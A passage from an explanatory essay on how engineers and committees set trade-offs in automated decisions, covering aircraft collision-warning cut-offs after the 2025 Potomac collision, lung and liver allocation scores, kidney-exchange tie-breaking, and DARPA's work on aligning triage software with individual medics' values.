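But many designs can pass such a test. One might use nearly all of the improvement to prevent collisions and another might use it to reduce alerts, and both would be equally acceptable under the test. Holland and colleagues gave priority to safety in their analysis, but once ACAS X was safer than TCAS, they spent most of their effort making it less disruptive.

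The rule can also block a good trade-off. If a design would prevent half of the remaining near collisions but cause slightly more reversals than TCAS, a committee that applied the rule strictly would have to reject it, even though most passengers and probably most pilots would want it.

The team didn't apply the rule that strictly. Cases of strengthened advice rose by 6%, which Holland and colleagues accepted because ACAS X starts with mild advice and strengthens it if the aircraft keep getting closer, while TCAS often starts with a disruptive order and then weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times and ACAS X only 14 times. This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on a judgement about which kind of change bothers pilots less, and the rule was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

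The rule's most serious weakness is that it carries over the old system's omissions. If TCAS does nothing in some situation, a successor that also does nothing counts as no worse. For example, TCAS gives no resolution advisories close to the ground, and ACAS Xa kept the same cut-off altitudes.

### Finding a trade-off from a few comparisons

Engineers could instead ask the parties how much disruption they would accept for more safety. Few people can say numerically how bad an alert is compared with a near collision, but most experts can look at two sets of test results and say which they prefer. Katz and colleagues suggest preference elicitation, which infers the trade-off from such choices, to find the balance stakeholders want without demanding much effort from them.

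In an invented example, an expert compares two designs on the same set of test encounters. Design A has 20 near collisions and 4,000 alerts, and design B has 30 near collisions and 2,000 alerts. If the expert prefers B, avoiding 2,000 alerts matters more to them than avoiding 10 near collisions, so they must weight each alert at more than 10 / 2,000 = 0.005 near collisions. The engineer then offers a choice between A and a design with 40 near collisions and 3,000 alerts. If the expert prefers A, avoiding 20 near collisions matters more to them than avoiding 1,000 alerts, so the weight must be below 20 / 1,000 = 0.02.

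Two answers have narrowed the weight of an alert to between 0.005 and 0.02 of a near collision. The next pair should split that range. For instance, asking whether 1,000 fewer alerts would justify 10 more near collisions tests a weight of 0.01. Fewer questions are needed when either answer would rule out a large part of the range. With more measures, such as reversals and crossings, each answer rules out some combinations of weights.

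Experts also make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a Bayesian version of the method treats each answer as uncertain evidence. It starts with a probability for every possible set of weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the sets that would explain that answer and lowers the probability of the others. One careless answer therefore shifts the estimate without ruining it.

This would be more open than trial and error, because critics could examine the questions and answers, but the engineers would still choose the experts. A controller at a busy airport might give much more weight to avoiding an alert than a pilot who has had a near miss would, and the method would estimate both weights accurately without showing which to use. The stakeholders Katz and colleagues mention at this point are the FAA, a European air traffic research programme, potential vendors and pilots'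 associations. Passengers could answer the same questions, much as members of the public have done for organ allocation, but they would need help to imagine what 1,000 extra alerts are like in a cockpit.

The expert also sees only the measures presented. If neither design issues alerts below a certain altitude, comparing them will not show whether the expert objects to that.

### The collision near Washington

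On the night of 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the airliner and all three in the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings a year later.

According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the airliner's TCAS worked as designed. It announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision but gave no instruction to climb or level off, because TCAS does not issue any resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet above sea level.

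The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. The crew were flying a demanding approach in the dark, and the announcement didn't tell them where to look. To find out, they would have had to check a cockpit display before searching outside, where the helicopter's lights were hard to distinguish from the city's. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact. It had no collision avoidance system and wasn't required to have one.

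The cut-off was justified when engineers introduced it. Early versions of TCAS gave resolution advisories to landing aircraft because of other aircraft waiting on the ground to take off. Trials before the full introduction of TCAS led its designers to raise the altitude limit. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so designers could now prevent many of these false alarms in other ways, but nobody adjusted the cut-off.

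Below a certain altitude, a cut-off makes the cost of a resolution advisory infinite in the cost function, so the system won't tell the pilots how to avoid a collision, however likely it becomes. This is defensible for an order to descend, which could fly the aircraft into the ground, but harder to defend for an order to climb or level off when another aircraft is directly ahead.

Pilots may not know that this limit exists. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving resolution advisories, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who doesn't know the limit could take the lack of an advisory to mean that the other aircraft isn't a serious threat.

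The NTSB mainly blames the FAA, rather than the cut-off, for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failing to review the route and ignoring warnings about it. It also blames the air traffic system for relying on pilots to keep apart by eye to maintain an efficient flow of traffic, and the helicopter crew for failing to do so effectively. It lists overworked controllers and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors to its pilots as further causes, and the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

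An alert that seems unnecessary to the crew can still be useful to someone studying where aircraft come too close, but the cost function counts alerts only as a cost. The investigation also found that between April 2023 and March 2025, aircraft within ten nautical miles of the airport received about 15 resolution advisories per month. Helicopters routinely triggered them for airliners on approach, but the helicopter operators mostly never found out. One operator changed its procedures after learning about its part in these events.

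### Would lower cut-offs have helped?

The NTSB had Lincoln Laboratory simulate the accident with different equipment. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed every resolution advisory, usually after five seconds. The laboratory ran each version at least 100 times with varying sensor errors and counted near collisions.

| Equipment | Result in the accident scenario |
|---|---|
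| ACAS Xa on the airliner with today's cut-off | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| TCAS with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr, the unfinished helicopter version, on the helicopter | Risk more than 50% lower, with no change to the airliner's cut-off |

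Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would therefore have given the crew a little more time but no instruction. The largest improvement came from changing a limit that both systems share.

These figures show what lower cut-offs could do in one accident, but not how many extra alerts they would produce during thousands of safe landings. A false order to climb during a landing could be dangerous. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower cut-offs are feasible and to require them on existing aircraft only if the evaluation shows they are safe.

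RTCA set up a working group, called a tiger team, to study the same question. NASA researchers asked pilots for their views to support the group's work (Rorie and Sadler, 2026, *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*). In a four-hour online session, the pilots went through illustrated scenarios with the existing and modified behaviour of ACAS Xa. They answered questions after each scenario and then discussed it. They unanimously favoured lower cut-offs, provided the change didn't significantly increase unnecessary alerts near the ground.

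That proviso contains most of the original conflict. Almost anyone would accept a safer system with no drawbacks, just as people overstate their support for a value in a survey without a budget. The committee needs to know how many false orders to climb the pilots would accept for each collision prevented. It could find out with comparisons like those described above, once simulations have produced realistic numbers for several altitudes. Controllers should answer the same questions, because they would have to fit each aircraft that aborts a landing back into the traffic.

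Still, the unanimity is informative, because unnecessary alerts annoy pilots most directly and the cut-off exists partly to spare them. If even they want it lower, the case for leaving it unchanged is much weaker.

### Decisions since the accident

ACAS X has had very little effect on safety so far. RTCA's standard for ACAS Xa dates from 2018, but no aircraft was using the system operationally when the NTSB reported in January 2026. European regulators accepted the standard only in March 2025, and until then Boeing and Airbus wouldn't install equipment they couldn't certify for European airspace. American rules still allow manufacturers to produce existing TCAS models. The NTSB wants the FAA to require the appropriate version of ACAS X to be installed on new aircraft and retrofitted on older ones.

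It also wants more aircraft to use ADS-B In, which receives the position and speed that other aircraft broadcast. With a suitable display, ADS-B In could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision by announcing the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height. ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), from the main American airline pilots' union, supports wider use of ADS-B In. This was part of the ROTOR Act, a bill that the Senate passed unanimously in December 2025.

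In a detailed analysis, the NTSB objected that the House of Representatives' own bill, the ALERT Act, didn't fully carry out the board's recommendation on cut-offs. The bill would require the FAA to study lower altitudes in consultation with industry and labour, but a committee of industry, manufacturers and labour would then only have to consider the results. The NTSB complained that it had no seat on the committee, and the groups it lists as members don't include passengers.

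The FAA has also resisted some of the recommendations. In September 2026 the NTSB judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses inadequate, including its position on ADS-B In (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). On 7 December, negotiators from both houses of Congress announced a compromise, which Congress still has to pass. It would require aircraft that already have to broadcast their position to have ADS-B In by the end of 2031 (Corry, 2026, *USA lawmakers push ADS-B In collision-avoidance mandate toward 2031*). It could also change how some military aircraft fly (Werner, 2026, *Congress Finally Reaches Deal For Updated Flight Safety Regulations*).

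*FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA made permanent its restrictions on letting pilots keep apart by eye in busy airspace when helicopters are involved. This partly avoids the conflict between safety and unnecessary alerts, because aircraft that stay further apart are less likely to collide and also trigger fewer alerts. However, helicopter operators and controllers lose some flexibility.

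ADS-B In would give crews earlier and more useful warnings, but not instructions to climb or descend. A landing crew would still get no such instructions below 900 feet unless the FAA and the standards committees also lower the cut-off.

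## Organ allocation: weights set in public

The people who rewrote the American rules for allocating donated lungs asked patients, clinicians and the public how much each consideration should count, then published the answers and the final weights. Collision warnings posed a similar balancing problem, but engineers tuned the penalty for an alert by trial and error, and passengers do not sit on the committees that approve the warnings.

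The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing organs from deceased donors in the United States. When lungs become available, software ranks the candidates on the waiting list, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. A hospital can decline an offer, so people still make the final decision, but a candidate far down the list may never get an offer.

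The candidates' claims conflict because the sickest may die within days, while healthier ones may live longer with the new lungs. Hospitals and the organisations that recover organs have to arrange and pay for flights. Donor families may care most that the donated lungs are not wasted.

Until 2023 the software sorted candidates into 36 classes, mainly by distance, age and blood type, and compared individuals only within a class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for OPTN's board, point out that a much sicker candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor could rank below a healthier one at 249, because the first boundary was at 250. On 9 March 2023 the lung composite allocation score, which is a weighted sum, replaced this priority order.

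### What earns points

Each candidate can get up to 100 points. OPTN changed the weights in May 2026, for reasons explained below.

| Part of the score | Who gets more points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Candidates likely to die within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | Candidates likely to live longer in the five years after it | 25 | 23.61 |
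| Blood type | Candidates compatible with fewer donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | Candidates whose immune systems would reject more donors' lungs | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | Candidates whom fewer donors' lungs would fit | 5 | 4.72 |
| Childhood | Candidates who joined the list before turning 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Earlier donation | Candidates who once donated an organ themselves | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance | Candidates at hospitals near the donor | 10 | 15 |

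The weights are only part of the objective, because each part also has a scale that converts medical facts into points. The scale for survival is a straight line, so every extra day counts the same. The scale for urgency is a steep curve. If a candidate can expect to live d of the next 365 days without a transplant, the original formula gives

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

points. Someone expected to live half the year gets only 4.2 of the 25 points, and someone expected to live 30 days gets about 19. Miller and Alcorn justify the curve by what a lost day means for the chance of another offer. A person who can wait four days loses a quarter of that chance each day, while a person who can wait 100 days loses 1%.

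These formulas let readers work out what a weight means for patients. For example, the 20 points for childhood are about equal to the difference in points between an adult expected to survive the whole year and one expected to live 24 days. A teenager who joins the list the day before turning 18 gets all 20 points, but would get none by joining a day later.

When the score fits a patient badly, the hospital can ask a review board for an exception. The board can adjust any part of the score except distance.

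### Weights from pairwise comparisons

To find out what people thought the weights should be, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The method calculates weights from comparisons of two considerations at a time. Participants rated each pair from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is extremely important compared with the other).

Suppose someone says that urgency counts twice as much as survival after transplant and four times as much as travel, and that survival counts twice as much as travel. These answers go into a grid, where each row shows how strongly one consideration outweighs the others. With three considerations, multiplying the numbers in a row and taking the cube root gives that consideration's relative importance.

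| | Urgency | Survival | Travel | Product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4/7 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/7 |
| Travel | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/7 |

The cube roots add up to 3.5, and dividing each by this total gives the weights.

The third answer in this example followed from the first two. If urgency counts twice as much as survival, and survival twice as much as travel, urgency should count four times as much as travel. People's answers aren't always this consistent. If the same person had said that urgency and travel matter equally, the method would still have produced weights by spreading the contradiction across all three, giving about 41% for urgency, 33% for survival and 26% for travel.

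Saaty's check for inconsistency uses the grid's largest eigenvalue, which equals 3 for a perfectly consistent grid of three considerations and is higher for any other. Here it is about 3.22. Half of the excess over 3 is 0.11, and dividing that by 0.58, Saaty's average for grids filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.19. The usual advice is to ask the person to reconsider when the ratio exceeds 0.10. If the person had said that urgency counts twice as much as travel, the ratio would have been about 0.05, and the analyst would have accepted weights of 49%, 31% and 20%.

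A low ratio shows that a participant's answers are consistent with each other, but not that the participant thought about them. Someone who rates every pair as equal gets a perfect result.

Averaging can also produce weights that nobody believes are right. If one person says that urgency is nine times as important as survival and another says the reverse, the usual average (the geometric mean) gives them equal weight. Something similar happened in the lung exercise. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that both patients and hospital professionals gave some extreme answers in each direction on urgency and survival, so the averages only moderately favored one or the other.

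### Who answered, and how they differed

The exercise had 196 participants and took them eight minutes on average. It involved 15 comparisons between the six main considerations and one between two kinds of travel efficiency, which leaves about half a minute per comparison.

According to the minutes of OPTN's lung committee (OPTN, 2020), 44% of the participants worked at transplant hospitals and 31% came from the patient group. Another 9% worked for organ recovery organisations, 7% were other professionals, 5% were members of the general public and 4% worked in laboratories that test tissue compatibility. Of the 57 patient-group participants whom the minutes break down, two thirds were transplant recipients or their relatives. Only 17% (about ten people) were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was, and 8% (four or five people) were from donor families. Many of the patients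 lived around Washington, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

The people with the most at stake were a small part of the sample. Those too ill to fill in an online form were probably missing, and recipients had by definition survived the wait. OPTN staff told the committee that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. That is a fair reason not to treat the exercise as an opinion poll, but it doesn't make up for the missing groups.

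To stop hospital staff from dominating the result, Alcorn also calculated an average in which all six groups had equal weight. This gave about eight laboratory workers as much influence as about 86 hospital professionals. It did not give patients and the public more influence, because four of the six groups consisted of professionals, who were 64% of the participants and had 67% of the weight in the equal average.

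The table compares that average with the committee's own answers and the final score. It also includes an estimate of the weights implicit in the old rules, based on how they ranked candidates.

| Consideration | Old rules, estimated | Lung committee | Community, groups weighted equally | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
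| Childhood | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Earlier donation | not included | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

(The committee's published figures add up to only 91%, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

Almost nobody defended the old emphasis on distance, although the 81% depends on comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. The serious disagreement was over how to weigh urgency against survival. When the two weights are scaled to total 100%, the committee gave urgency about 75%, hospital professionals 56% and the general public 36%. Staff at the organisations that recover organs ranked a candidate's earlier donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. OPTN's staff thought this might come from the recovery staff's experience with kidneys,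 where earlier donors already had priority.

### From answers to a policy

The committee's members discussed the disagreements instead of simply adopting the community's weights, and staff sometimes asked them to explain the strengths of the view they opposed. The members then repeated the exercise, and OPTN had researchers simulate ten sets of weights in two rounds. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also showed how much progress toward one goal the committee would give up by pursuing another.

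One of the final choices was whether urgency should count as much as survival or twice as much. With 10% of the score for distance, equal weights led to 260 simulated deaths on the waiting list, compared with 231 when urgency counted double. Equal weights also led to slightly fewer deaths within two years of transplant (23.44% of recipients against 23.71%). On these numbers alone, counting urgency double looks better. The case for equal weights depends on the community's answers and on longer-term survival, which the comparison didn't cover. Both options were far better than the old rules, which led to 435 simulated deaths.

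The committee also changed the measure that one of the weights applied to. Participants had compared urgency with survival for one year after the transplant. Several commented that a year was too short, so the committee extended it to five, but nobody had weighted five-year survival, which the score now uses. One participant who favoured urgency had written, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes."

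### The harm to patients with blood type O

The new score seemed to work well. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution* compares the first year under the score with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. Removals from the list because a patient had died or become too sick fell 29%, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. A comparison of two years can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes, such as the supply of donors, but the simulations had also predicted a fall in deaths.

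Patients with blood type O did worse under the new score. They can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules partly protected them by ranking candidates who had the donor's own blood type ahead of those with a compatible one. The new score replaced that preference with points. The committee had expected type O patients to gain because the simulations predicted it.

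OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* (2023) reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 in the six months before the policy change to 601 in the six months after, while lung-alone transplants rose from 1,387 to 1,543. If both counts cover the same operations, the type O share dropped from about 47% to 39%.

The cause was an error in the simulations. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* explains that in July 2023 OPTN found the simulations hadn't screened out incompatible blood types. This would have made type O patients seem easier to match than they are. The public consultation and the careful choice of weights had relied on these simulations, and no participant in the exercise could have spotted the mistake.

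The board approved a correction on 22 September, and it took effect five days later. It gave type O patients the full 5 points for blood type, with about 2.2 for type B, 0.3 for type A and none for type AB. In the first three months, lung-alone transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%, and deaths on the waiting list stayed level or fell for every blood type, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

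OPTN could make this repair quickly for two reasons. It had committed in advance to a prediction for type O patients and published results by blood type within months, so the failure was visible. And because the score is a sum of separate parts, the board could change one scale without redesigning the rest.

OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found that the type O transplant rate had stayed higher after the correction and that deaths on the waiting list remained lower overall. Children's waiting-list mortality was about the same as before, even though the score gives children many points. Survival six months after transplant hadn't changed either, but six months is too early to test a score designed around five years. A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, also finds higher transplant rates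 and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with some inequities remaining.

### The emergency change of 2025

The next revision went very differently. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in the number of organs given to patients out of the ranked order, which had coincided with the new score. This was a real problem, because the ranking can't protect patients when hospitals and recovery organisations bypass it. OPTN's board decided to address this before making further improvements for type O patients. On 20 November it used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, reasoning that shorter distances would make the ranking easier to follow. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the change, which took effect on 7 May 2026.

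Every other part of the score shrank by the same proportion. Type O patients now get 4.72 points instead of 5, which critics describe as a partial reversal of the correction. Two adults at the same distance from the donor still rank in the same order, because all their other points shrank together. The change matters when candidates are at different distances.

Distance matters more than its new weight suggests, because the board also replaced the distance scale. Calculations from the formulas in the update show that a candidate 800 nautical miles from the donor used to get 2.1 points fewer than one 50 miles away, and now gets 8 points fewer. The gap is nearly four times as large, although the weight rose by only half. Most of the increase comes from the new scale falling steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles.

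Suppose the nearer candidate can expect to live 292 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and the two are otherwise identical. Under the original score, the distant candidate ranked higher if expected to live less than about 209 days. The threshold is now about 104 days.

One version in the 2021 simulations gave distance 15% of the weight and weighted urgency and survival equally. It cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles and raised deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269. It used the old distance scale and kept the points for childhood and biology unchanged, so it is only a rough guide to the new policy.

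The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change and that the public had no chance to comment before the board voted. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation criticised the evidence and the use of the emergency procedure. In comments under the web version of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two doctors who run a Florida transplant programme argue that older patients with scarred lungs deteriorate quickly and often depend on distant donors. Another physician writes that closer scrutiny had already brought out-of-order transplants back down to their earlier level.

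OPTN's monitoring plan should help test that last claim, because it treats the months of closer scrutiny before May 2026 as a separate period. If the problem had mostly disappeared by then, the board changed the objective to fix something enforcement could fix. OPTN expects the change to reduce out-of-order transplants without eliminating them. Public comment ran until 3 July 2026, and the emergency change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

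Although the two revisions used the same formula, patients had far less influence over the second. Publishing the weights let critics object in detail and work out who would lose, but it did not require the board to consult them first.

### Britain's liver score

Britain chose a measure of benefit instead of a list of separately weighted considerations. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in 2018. It replaced a system in which regional centres received livers and then chose patients mainly by need. The scheme was meant to increase the years of life gained from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

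For most patients, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as expected survival over five years with a liver from this donor, minus expected survival over five years on the waiting list. Two statistical models estimate these survival figures from earlier patients' records.

Subtracting one from the other doesn't require anyone to set a weight for urgency or age, which makes the method look neutral, but someone still had to choose the five years. An invented example shows the effect of that choice.

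| Patient | Years of life in the next 5, without and with a transplant | Benefit over 5 years | Years of life in the next 20, without and with a transplant | Benefit over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.5 and 4.6 | 1.1 | 6 and 17 | 11 |
| Aged 65 | 1.5 and 4.0 | 2.5 | 2 and 9 | 7 |

The older patient gains more over five years and gets the liver, but the younger patient would gain more and get it if benefit were measured over 20 years. The five-year score leaves out any benefit after the fifth year, which is when most of the younger patient's benefit would come.

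The cap may not be the only cause. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024), Attia, Webb and colleagues found that the score predicts more benefit for older patients. In their modelling, some older patients who weren't ill enough to qualify for the waiting list would outrank many younger patients with severe disease. The website agediscrimination.info reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

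The measure can also work against people with liver cancer. If the rest of the liver still functions well, a model may predict long survival without a transplant, and so a small benefit. Meanwhile the tumour may grow until a transplant is no longer possible. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) argued that the formula's strange results showed why it needed to be transparent. The service had found through its monitoring that the score unintentionally disadvantaged cancer patients, and it adjusted the score.

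Seven patient organisations set out their objections in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in young adults. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list, but they asked the service to look beyond five years, review the weight on age, publish the calculation in a form patients could follow, and check whether the cancer adjustment had worked.

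They also asked for quality of life to count, which the score ignores. One patient had waited over three years, too ill to work, and wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another described an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Such patients may be in no immediate danger of dying, so a score based only on survival gives them little priority however badly they suffer.

### The transplant service's reply

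The service answered that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible with too few livers. Its evidence supports part of this. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell after 2018 and that survival after transplant didn't get worse. The service also used five years because, as the patient groups acknowledge, it lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme. Predictions for 20 years would have been much less certain.

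These points justify using the score in 2018 better than they justify keeping it. The fall in deaths on the waiting list shows success on one of the scheme's two stated aims. The other was to add years of life, and a five-year measure can't show whether the scheme does that. But a longer horizon would favour younger patients almost by design, and some older people who now get a liver would die without one.

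The American lung score also uses a five-year horizon, but the doctors in Florida complain that it disadvantages older patients. It adds urgency over one year to expected survival over five years after the transplant, so an older patient with a shorter expected life after the transplant loses points. The British score subtracts expected survival without a transplant over the same five years, so a young patient who could live for several years without one loses priority.

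The service did revise the British score in the meantime. It updated the estimates in October 2022 and removed the effect of one factor, whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, in May 2023, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. It then commissioned a wider review. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft of September 2025, describes the main recommendations:

- a score based on need, which could include quality of life
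- no use of age as an unadjusted factor
- a tool for calculating a patient's score
- a way to appeal

PSC Support welcomed these but wanted safeguards during the change. Hospitals still choose who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, and some have used this freedom to help patients left waiting under the national score. If the service removed this freedom before the new score had been shown to work, those patients would lose their only way around the formula. The charity was also concerned that, after more than five years, the service had still not made some adjustments it had agreed to. The American board, by comparison, corrected the type O problem within three months of finding the error.

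The review was complete by January 2026. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had criticised the formula in 2023, would lead its implementation. The recommendations would make need the main basis for priority again, as it was before 2018, but nationally and with a broader definition of need.

### Public judgements about kidneys

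Researchers have also tried to build public judgements into software for kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The software normally looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but often several sets tie and it has to pick one.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked members of the public to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. A statistical model turned the choices into a weight for each type of patient. The software maximised the number of transplants first and used the weights only to break ties, so the public's preferences cannot reduce the number of transplants in any one round, but they do affect who gets one. A type of patient whom the public likes less can repeatedly lose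 ties, and some people would object to penalising a patient for drinking, however many participants approve.

Language models could make such choices without a survey, but they don't reliably choose as people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave several models similar dilemmas. The models ranked the patients' characteristics quite differently from human participants. People also often expressed indecision, but the models rarely did, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of examples brought the models' answers closer to the human ones.

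The lack of indecision may be the more serious fault in a system that advises doctors, because a confident recommendation hides when two patients have equally strong claims. Training a model to imitate people can restore some of that indecision, but the designers still have to choose whose judgements it should imitate.

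## Battlefield triage: fitting the system to one trusted medic

OPTN's lung committee had to turn conflicting answers from patients, doctors and the public into one set of weights for everybody. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, doesn't use a common set of weights. Its researchers measure how a particular medic decides when experts disagree, then set the software to decide the same way, so the system's priorities vary with the medic's.

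DARPA set out its reasons in *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Developers normally test a system against correct answers, but experienced medics may disagree about which of two wounded people to treat first. Matt Turek, the programme's manager, also rejected using a single fixed set of values because combat situations and commanders' intentions change too much.

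The approach borrows from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree slightly about the edge of an organ or a tumour, so researchers accept an algorithm's outline if it falls within the range that experts drew. The comparison is limited because radiologists are all trying to locate an edge that exists, while two medics who disagree about whether a bomber deserves to wait for treatment aren't estimating the same fact.

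Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. Delegation goes further than decision support, but the same method can determine what a system recommends, and some of the programme's researchers describe their prototypes as decision-support tools.

### Four attributes

The programme describes each medic by "key decision-making attributes", traits other than medical skill that shape difficult choices. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four of these attributes. The examples in the table are invented.

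| Attribute | What it measures | What a medic with a high score might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat a driver's victim before the reckless driver |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when in danger | Wait for the shooting to stop before reaching a patient |
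| Search or stay | How far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found | Leave a patient to check the next building |

Other teams in the programme used different lists of attributes. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) contains 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness and moral desert, which is close to merit focus. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute. The paper's definition of fairness rules out valuing anyone more for their group membership or earlier actions, so it would class a medic with a strong merit or affiliation focus as unfair.

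The researchers still make part of the choice, because a profile contains only the attributes they decide to measure. In 2025, DARPA told prospective contractors in its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* that there was no standard list of attributes and that it wanted ones that predict trust. An attribute can predict trust even if medics ought not to act on it.

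### From a profile to a choice

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to steer a language model to a profile. In one of its scenarios, an army medic is treating casualties after an attack on a remote base. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat American and other casualties neutrally. Two patients arrive together, a soldier from the medic's own unit with substantial internal injuries and an enemy fighter with a severe puncture wound in the thigh.

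The model estimates how strongly each choice expresses one attribute, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is given a definition of the attribute and a few scored examples, and it doesn't pick a choice directly. The attribute here is affiliation focus, which Adams and colleagues call "ingroup bias", a name that makes it sound much more like a fault. Treating the soldier first scores 100 and treating the enemy first scores 0.

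The software picks the choice whose score is closest to the medic's own. If the medic's score is 90, treating the soldier first is 10 points away and treating the enemy first is 90 points away, so the software picks the soldier. If the medic's score is 10, the distances are reversed and the software picks the enemy.

Without a profile, the model chose the enemy fighter and cited the rules of engagement. With the profile set to 90, the system chose the soldier and gave closer affiliation as the reason. The soldier may well be the more urgent case, since internal injuries can kill quickly, but the calculation does not include the severity of anyone's injuries.

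Picking the option with the nearest score can also exaggerate a mild preference. If the two options score 100 and 0, every profile above 50 leads to the same choice. A medic who treats the comrade first in 60% of such cases has an average score of 60, but a system set to 60 would treat the comrade first every time. Less extreme scores would reduce this effect. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) preserves more of the variation by recording the whole spread of a medic's choices instead of a single number.

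When a profile has several attributes, *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) selects the option whose scores have the smallest straight-line distance from it. For example, suppose a medic scores 80 on merit focus and 20 on affiliation focus. Treating patient A first scores 10 and 50 on these attributes, and treating patient B first scores 70 and 60. The distances are √(70² + 30²) ≈ 76 for A and √(10² + 40²) ≈ 41 for B, so B goes first. This formula weights both attributes equally. The designers could weight them differently, so even when a system copies a medic's values, someone else has to decide how to combine them.

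### The test with military medics

McVay and colleagues tested whether people trust a system more when it decides as they do. The procedure had four steps:

1. The medic answers a set of triage dilemmas, from which the researchers calculate a score for each attribute.
2. The researchers select one target profile close to the medic's own and another far from it.
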